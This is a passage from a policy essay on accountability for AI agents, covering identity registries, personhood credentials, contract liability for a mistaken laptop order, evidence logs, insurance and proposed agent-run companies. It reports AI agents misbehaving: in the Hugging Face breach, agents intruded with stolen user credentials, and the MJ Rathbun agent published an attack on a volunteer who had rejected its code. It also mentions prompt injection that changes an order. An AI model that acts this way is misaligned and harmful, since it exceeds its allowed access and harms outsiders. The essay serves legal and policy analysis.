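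Splitting the records, as the Chinese system does, also limits what one theft can reveal. A thief would need both the Ministry's records of people and the Center's records of agents to link the two. A registry that derives every pseudonym from one secret has no such protection. A thief with the secret and a list of three million agents could compute their pseudonyms at a thousand suppliers within an hour on an ordinary computer, since that takes only three billion calculations. The registry should therefore keep the secret in protected hardware. Changing the secret regularly would limit the damage from a theft, but suppliers would no longer recognise returning customers unless the registry linked their old and new pseudonyms.

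### Proof that a human is behind an agent

Sometimes a website only needs to know that a real person is involved. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. Each issuer may give a person only one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each website, and nobody can link these pseudonyms or trace the holder's activity, even if the websites and the issuer collude.

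In a typical design, her phone computes the pseudonym from the website's name and a secret that never leaves the phone. A registry can't reverse this pseudonym because it doesn't have the secret. The website can still limit her to one account or ban her. If the website accepts five issuers, one person could have up to five accounts, which is far fewer than a fraudster could create with email addresses.

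Adler and colleagues based the idea on two things AI couldn't do in 2024: pass as a person offline and break the best cryptography. The second assumption needs regular review as models improve. People can also rent their credentials to others, although the limit of one per person makes it expensive to collect many.

World, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has the largest deployment for agents. It scans people's irises to check that each person enrols only once. Its AgentKit lets a verified person delegate proof of this check to an agent, which can then show that it is backed by a unique human without revealing who. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports World's own figure of nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries.

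World first offered AgentKit to developers and later opened it to individuals, who can connect agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Users connect an agent by generating an API key (Unchained, *World expands AgentKit*). Someone who copied the key might be able to pass off another agent as the user's. World has since released a toolkit for zero-knowledge identity proofs on phones (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). In October it began offering banks liveness checks combined with agent verification (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

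Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects biometric data. In 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that World's 2023 collection there was illegal, and Spain ordered World to delete the iris data it had collected. The Defiant also reports a broader criticism, that a global identity system built on iris scans creates risks that cryptography can't remove. People can't replace their eyes the way they can replace a stolen password. This objection applies to World more than to personhood credentials in general. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a design study, describes iris patterns as a conclusive marker for such systems, but Adler and colleagues (2024) note that a government could instead give one credential to each holder of a tax number. Three of the 2024 paper's writers worked at OpenAI, though the paper doesn't endorse any particular system.

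A personhood credential would not help the laptop supplier much, because it shows that some human is involved but not which company owes 38,000 euros. It is better suited to a shop that wants to limit buyers to two concert tickets each.

### Public ownership registers and data protection

In November 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a 2018 directive's requirement that member states open their registers of companies' beneficial owners to everyone. The court found that the requirement interfered with private life and data protection more than was strictly necessary. Anyone could have looked up an owner's financial interests, and once people had copied the data, the owner would have had little control over its use. One of the claimants feared that publication would expose his family to kidnapping and extortion.

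The ruling still allowed access for people whom the court recognised as having a legitimate interest in the registers' data, including journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering, and people likely to do business with a company. Transparency campaigners objected that the ruling would make investigations harder for journalists. Luxembourg and the Netherlands quickly suspended public access. A 2024 directive now requires access for people with a legitimate interest.

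An EU registry that showed every visitor the name of the person behind an agent would probably face the same objection. It would be easier to defend if it disclosed the name only to someone with a pending deal, such as the laptop supplier.

European data protection law also requires a registry to have a lawful purpose, collect no more data than it needs and delete data it no longer needs. These rules usually don't cover a company's own name, but they do cover the names of its owner and employees. Pseudonyms remain personal data for a registry that can link them back to people. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held that they might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the person. A supplier that never receives names may therefore have fewer duties, which gives it a reason not to ask for names.

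Permanent public records are harder to reconcile with the duty to delete. Lin and colleagues put the link between a user's record and her agents on a blockchain that anyone can query. The record doesn't need to contain her name, but someone who identified her through one agent could find the others. She also couldn't erase the link, whereas a conventional registry could delete it once the time limit for legal claims had passed.

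### The case for anonymous agents

People can read a newspaper or pay cash in a shop without identifying themselves, and they have good reasons to want the same privacy when they use an agent. If a journalist's agent downloaded a company's price lists under a traceable identifier, the company might realise that someone was investigating it. A shop that recognised an agent from earlier searches could raise the price for a buyer who seemed desperate. SpruceID argues that an agent reading public websites may have no reason to reveal who sent it.

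Dissidents face a greater danger, because the state they criticise may control the escrow. He and colleagues favour state escrow where companies are the main threat, and credentials that people control themselves where the state is. They advise "do not deploy escrow here" if the courts can't restrain whoever has the tracing power, but decline to judge whether China's courts can. China's system also lets the State Information Center disable all of one person's agents when authorised government agencies request it, and the paper leaves open how that person could appeal.

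Tracing powers also tend to expand. A government might introduce them for serious crime and later use them for unpaid fines. He and his colleagues recommend an independent overseer, expiry dates for the powers, and published statistics on their use. They also argue that countries with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from countries without such courts, unless the request meets the legal standards of the country receiving it. Such refusals would protect exiled critics, but could leave an honest foreign supplier unable to find out who owes it money.

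The main argument against anonymity is that victims need someone to sue. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse. According to He and colleagues, monitoring, rating or restricting an agent may prevent some harm, but none of these gives the victim a defendant. Their system doesn't let victims identify the principal, so victims depend on the authorities to start a trace. A trace may also end at a straw principal, who stands in for the real one.

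This argument is weaker for people who can protect themselves in advance. The laptop supplier, for example, can require an anonymous buyer to pay before it ships the laptop. The argument is much stronger for people who never chose to deal with the agent, such as someone it defames. Anonymity therefore seems reasonable for agents that only read websites within a rate limit or buy ordinary goods with prepaid money, but harder to justify for agents that can seriously harm outsiders.

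Publishing remains the hardest case because an escrow that helps a defamed person find the culprit can also help a government find a critic. The keyholders have to judge which kind of request they have received. Choosing keyholders in several countries would make it harder for one government to force them to reveal a name, but it would also make a genuine victim wait longer.

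## Who answers when an identified agent causes harm?

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 400 laptops instead of 40. At 950 euros each, the bill comes to 380,000 euros instead of 38,000. The agent's credentials are valid, so the supplier knows which agent placed the order and which firm it works for, but not whether the firm has to pay.

The loss is smaller than the 342,000-euro difference if somebody notices the mistake quickly. If the supplier takes back 360 unopened machines, spends 2,000 euros on freight and resells them at a 10% discount, the loss is 36,200 euros. Who bears it depends on why the agent ordered too many and which country's law applies.

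Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act classifies risks but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. A court could still decide the laptop case under ordinary contract law, which in several countries treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, a computer program cannot be a legal agent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that an automated message is a declaration by the person using the system. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice.

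### Four ways to end up with 400 laptops

If a firm's owner tells an AI agent to "get laptops for the new office and take the best volume discount", and the agent orders 400 because the best discount starts there, the firm will probably have to pay. In the 49 American states that have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. In Germany, a firm can cancel an order that didn't express what it meant to order, but generally not one that it placed for bad reasons, and a court might well decide that this order was placed for bad reasons. The firm's claim against the software company is also weak, because the agent followed the owner's instructions.

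The buyer's best argument is that the supplier should have noticed the mistake. In an English case from 1939, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound, although the trade priced them per piece. The court refused to enforce the deal because the buyer of the skins must have realised the mistake. A supplier's sales clerk who knows that a customer has nine employees is in a similar position.

If the supplier's software accepted the order, however, no person noticed anything. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2020, after two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and found that the programmer hadn't known of a mistake, so the trades stood. Unlike that program, an AI agent can give different outputs for the same input, so its programmer's knowledge is a poorer guide to any particular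 deal. Under a simpler test suggested in a 2024 model law from the UN's trade law commission, the supplier couldn't rely on the order if the firm had no reason to expect it and the supplier knew or should have known that. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

If the agent exceeded a signed limit, the outcome depends on whether the supplier could see the limit. A supplier that receives a grant of authority for up to 40,000 euros and ships goods worth 380,000 can't claim it believed the agent had permission. Under the German rules on agents without authority, which a court would have to extend to software, the order would not bind the firm unless the firm approved it. A limit that exists only in the firm's settings protects the firm much less. In England and the United States, a principal generally has to honour the authority it appears to have given, even if it privately told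 its agent otherwise. The firm would then have to pay the supplier and ask the software company why the limit failed.

If a thief copied the agent's key and placed the order from his own computer, the firm has a good defence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2011 that an eBay account holder didn't have to honour a sale that someone else had made with her password, even if she had stored the password carelessly. Under UETA, the supplier could use the valid signature as evidence that the order came from the firm, but the firm could try to prove the theft.

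Prompt injection leaves the firm in a worse position, because its own agent signed the order. If a stranger planted the injected instructions, a court would probably treat the order like any other mistake by the agent. If the supplier itself planted them on its product page, German law would let the firm cancel the order for deception.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses a similar distinction in one of its definitions. The definition covers significant acts that nobody instructed, such as unauthorised payments, but excludes acts caused by prompt injection, which it treats as instructed by the attacker. The guidance concerns incident response, not liability, but both require someone to find out what the agent had read.

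Finally, the model may have made an error, so that the agent sent "400" when the owner had written "40". In a close German precedent from 2005, faulty software changed the price of a laptop on a seller's website from 2,650 to 245 euros, and the Federal Court of Justice let the seller cancel the sale. On the same reasoning, the firm whose agent placed the order could cancel if it acted promptly. It would have to compensate the supplier for relying on the order, which here might mean roughly the 36,200 euros, unless the supplier should have spotted the error.

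American law gives the firm less protection. UETA lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with a company's software, but it has no such rule for when a company's own software makes the mistake. The firm would need to show that the supplier had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the order would be unconscionable.

### Passing the loss on

After a model error, the firm will want the software company to reimburse it. If the service costs 300 euros a month and the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the firm would recover at most 3,600 euros of its 36,200. A German court might refuse to enforce such a cap if it is in the software company's standard terms, but small firms rarely sue over sums like this. The model's developer may have no contract with the firm.

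Product liability law won't fill the gap. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, and excludes property used solely for business. American courts also generally refuse product liability claims for purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

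Payment rules protect buyers better, but not buyers on credit. Had the firm paid by card, the EU's 2015 payment services directive would require a refund of any payment it didn't authorise, including one made with the stolen key. The directive also gives a payer eight weeks to reclaim some authorised payments made through the seller, if she hadn't agreed to an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably expect. That is quite close to the case of an agent that overspends under an open mandate, but banks can exclude this right in contracts with businesses. In the United States, the law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at 50 dollars, but use by someone with apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised, and giving an agent the card number may give it apparent authority.

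Consumers in the EU often have an easier option, because they can return most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Someone whose agent bought ten pairs of shoes instead of one would lose little more than the postage.

### Records that can settle the dispute

The four explanations can all produce an identical order for 400 laptops. To tell them apart, the parties need evidence from several places.

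| Record | What it would show | Who should keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Whether the agent exceeded a limit that the supplier could see | Firm and supplier |
| Request, and what the agent read | Whether the owner wrote "40", and whether planted text changed it | Software company, with a copy for the firm |
| Agent's version | Which model, instructions and tools the agent used, and whether an update came just before the error | Software company |
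| Approval | Whether a person saw "400" before agreeing | Firm |
| Signed order and receipt | What the supplier accepted and delivered, and when | Firm and supplier |

Gong would also record which counterparty the agent selected. A purchasing agent that always picks the same supplier might be following planted text, or its operator might be taking a commission.

Running the agent again doesn't replace these records, because the same model may order 40 on the second attempt and the product page may have changed. The version record is more useful because it allows comparison with other clients. If twelve of them also received ten times the quantity they wanted on the day of an update, the software company will find it hard to blame the owner's wording.

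The software company holds most of the evidence about its own mistakes, so the firm needs some protection against later edits to the log. The company could send the firm a digital fingerprint of the log every hour, which would expose any changes made afterward. The agent should not have permission to alter the log.

The records should last as long as somebody can sue. If the agent orders in December 2026 and the invoice falls due in January 2027, the supplier's claim under German law normally expires at the end of 2030. The limit is six years for most contracts in England and four years for sales of goods in most American states. German firms already have to keep business correspondence, including orders, for six years. The AI Act's minimum for logs is only six months, and it applies only to high-risk systems, which would not normally include a purchasing agent.

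Keeping everything for six years would create a privacy problem, because an agent may read thousands of pages and private emails. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the grant, version, approval, order and receipt for the full period, but delete the log of what the agent read once the firm has paid the invoice and accepted the goods, unless someone has raised a dispute.

### One agent traced, one not

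Two incidents in 2026 tested how well investigators can trace an unregistered agent. In July, an intruder breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

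In its technical report, OpenAI describes how the two companies traced the breach to its models. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd behavior during an internal test. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly confirmed that its models were behind the intrusion.

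Three separate matches make this attribution strong. Tracing the agents took about a week from the end of the intrusion and required no agent identifier. Checking credentials would have pointed to the wrong people, because the agents were using credentials of Hugging Face's users. But tracing worked because both companies had kept records and OpenAI came forward. An operator with something to hide could have deleted the stored files and said nothing. Tracing also didn't determine what OpenAI owed. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent, and The Record expected questions about liability to follow.

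The second case began in February, when the volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected code that an agent had submitted to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, responded by publishing a 1,100-word attack on him. In his series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Nobody had claimed the agent, and he had no way to find out who ran it.

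Shambaugh then asked for help with the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. A reader showed him how to extract the data, and he found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it revealed nothing about the owner. He invited the operator to come forward, anonymously if necessary, and to prove they controlled the agent by posting a unique key from one of its accounts.

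An operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reports that this person had used models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did, and had left it running for six days after the attack. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. Shambaugh had no logs beyond GitHub, so he could only estimate the odds. He gave a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a person posed as an agent.

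The operator's account could matter in court, because in the United States a private person who sues for defamation has to show at least negligence. Someone who tells an agent to answer critics without asking first, and never reads what it publishes, might well be negligent. But Shambaugh would first have to find out who the operator is. A court could order GitHub and the model providers to hand over what they know, which might be only a disposable email address.

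A registry would have helped more in this case than in the Hugging Face one. If GitHub had required agent accounts to have a verified principal, Shambaugh could have started with a name held in escrow. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't supposed to be on the internet, so they had no reason to present an identifier.

### When there is no one to sue

Some agents will have principals who hide, die or go bankrupt, and others may run with no principal at all. A supplier can refuse to serve these agents or demand payment in advance, but bystanders such as Shambaugh have neither option.

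Hadfield and colleagues suggest procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. Courts can already freeze property without knowing who owns it. In 2019, the English High Court issued an order against "persons unknown" over 96 bitcoins from a ransom payment, which investigators had traced to an exchange. Under maritime law, an unpaid creditor can have a ship arrested while its owner is abroad. An unpaid supplier could similarly have an agent's wallet frozen if the wallet holds money and a company controls access to it. Freezing won't work against an agent that keeps its own keys or spends its money as fast as it earns it. A mistaken freeze could stop an honest firm from paying wages, so the firm should get a prompt hearing.

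A deposit solves the problem in advance, but only up to its amount. Insurance can cover larger losses for a smaller payment. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of an agent causing a 50,000-euro loss. It should expect ten losses a year, totaling 500,000 euros. If the losses are independent, the yearly total would exceed a million euros less than once in 500 years.

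But agents often share a model. If all the losses came from a single faulty update with a 1% chance of happening each year, the average would still be 500,000 euros a year, but a bad year would cost 50 million. The insurer would have to hold far more capital or limit how many customers it accepts on the same model. Some insurers avoid the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Others insure it, and cover for losses from AI errors went on sale at Lloyd's of London in 2025.

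Insurance also requires somebody to buy a policy, which a hidden operator won't do. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. A similar fund for agents could have paid Shambaugh something even if nobody found the operator. Honest users would be paying for dishonest ones, though, so a fund makes sense only if untraceable agents remain fairly rare.

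Hosts are the other possible target, since every agent needs a computer and most need a model provider. Large online marketplaces in the EU must already collect a trader's name, address, payment details and registration number before the trader can sell to consumers. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers. A similar rule for agents could require hosts to know who pays for each agent, accept complaints, and stop an agent when there is good evidence of harm. NIST, NSA and CISA already recommend that organisations testing powerful agents set up a channel for reports from outsiders. Such a channel would have been useful to Shambaugh, who could appeal to the operator only through a blog. Duties on hosts can't cover an agent that runs an open model on its owner's computer, but the site where it publishes could still suspend its account.

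### Companies without people

If an agent has no principal whom others can sue, the law could let them sue the agent itself. Hadfield and colleagues discuss an "A-corp", a company that people create and own but agents run. It could own property, sign contracts, pay taxes and appear in court. A supplier might deal more readily with an agent that has its own assets and can be sued than with one that has no identifiable principal.

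Argentina has gone furthest, with a bill that President Javier Milei sent to the Senate in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The bill would create "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots, and it goes beyond the A-corp because human shareholders would be optional. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, points out that even the most autonomous type would need a human legal representative, as well as a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The bill was still pending in late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void that would make the country a laboratory of artificial impunity. In Delaware, where many large American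 companies are registered, an "Artificial Intelligence Company" was proposed in July 2026 and was still only a proposal when Hadfield and colleagues described it in August.

The main objection is that owners could use such companies to escape liability. Suppose the laptop firm's owner sets up an agent-run company with 1,000 euros and has it buy the laptops. The agent orders 400, the laptops disappear, and the supplier wins its case for 380,000 euros but collects only 1,000. On Stanciuc's description, Argentina's promoter wouldn't necessarily help, because an order placed two years after formation isn't an obligation at formation. The supplier could contact the legal representative, but signing for a company doesn't normally make a person liable for its debts.

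Defenders can fairly answer that people already do this with ordinary companies, but an agent could set up and abandon companies far faster if registration were cheap. Courts sometimes hold owners liable for abusing a company, but they usually require proof of what the owners did, and the owners of an agent-run company may have done almost nothing. If the company has no shareholders, there may be no owner to pursue.

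Hadfield and colleagues themselves doubt that personhood is necessary, because courts can already hold people responsible for agents under existing contract, property, negligence and company law. The laptop case supports their view, since in each version a court could choose among the firm, the supplier, the software company and a thief without treating the agent as a person. Personhood would add most where an agent has no principal, but a law that made such agents easier to create would also make the problem more common.

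A country that wants to experiment could require each company to have enough money behind it to cover the harm it might do. A fixed minimum wouldn't achieve this. Germany's standard limited company needs 25,000 euros of capital, which is less than 7% of the bill for 400 laptops. Tying the requirement to the agent's spending limit would be better. An agent that can order 380,000 euros' worth of goods on credit would then need assets, insurance or a human guarantor for that amount. The country should also record the company's beneficial owner, and make whoever can change or stop the agent liable if the required money isn't there.
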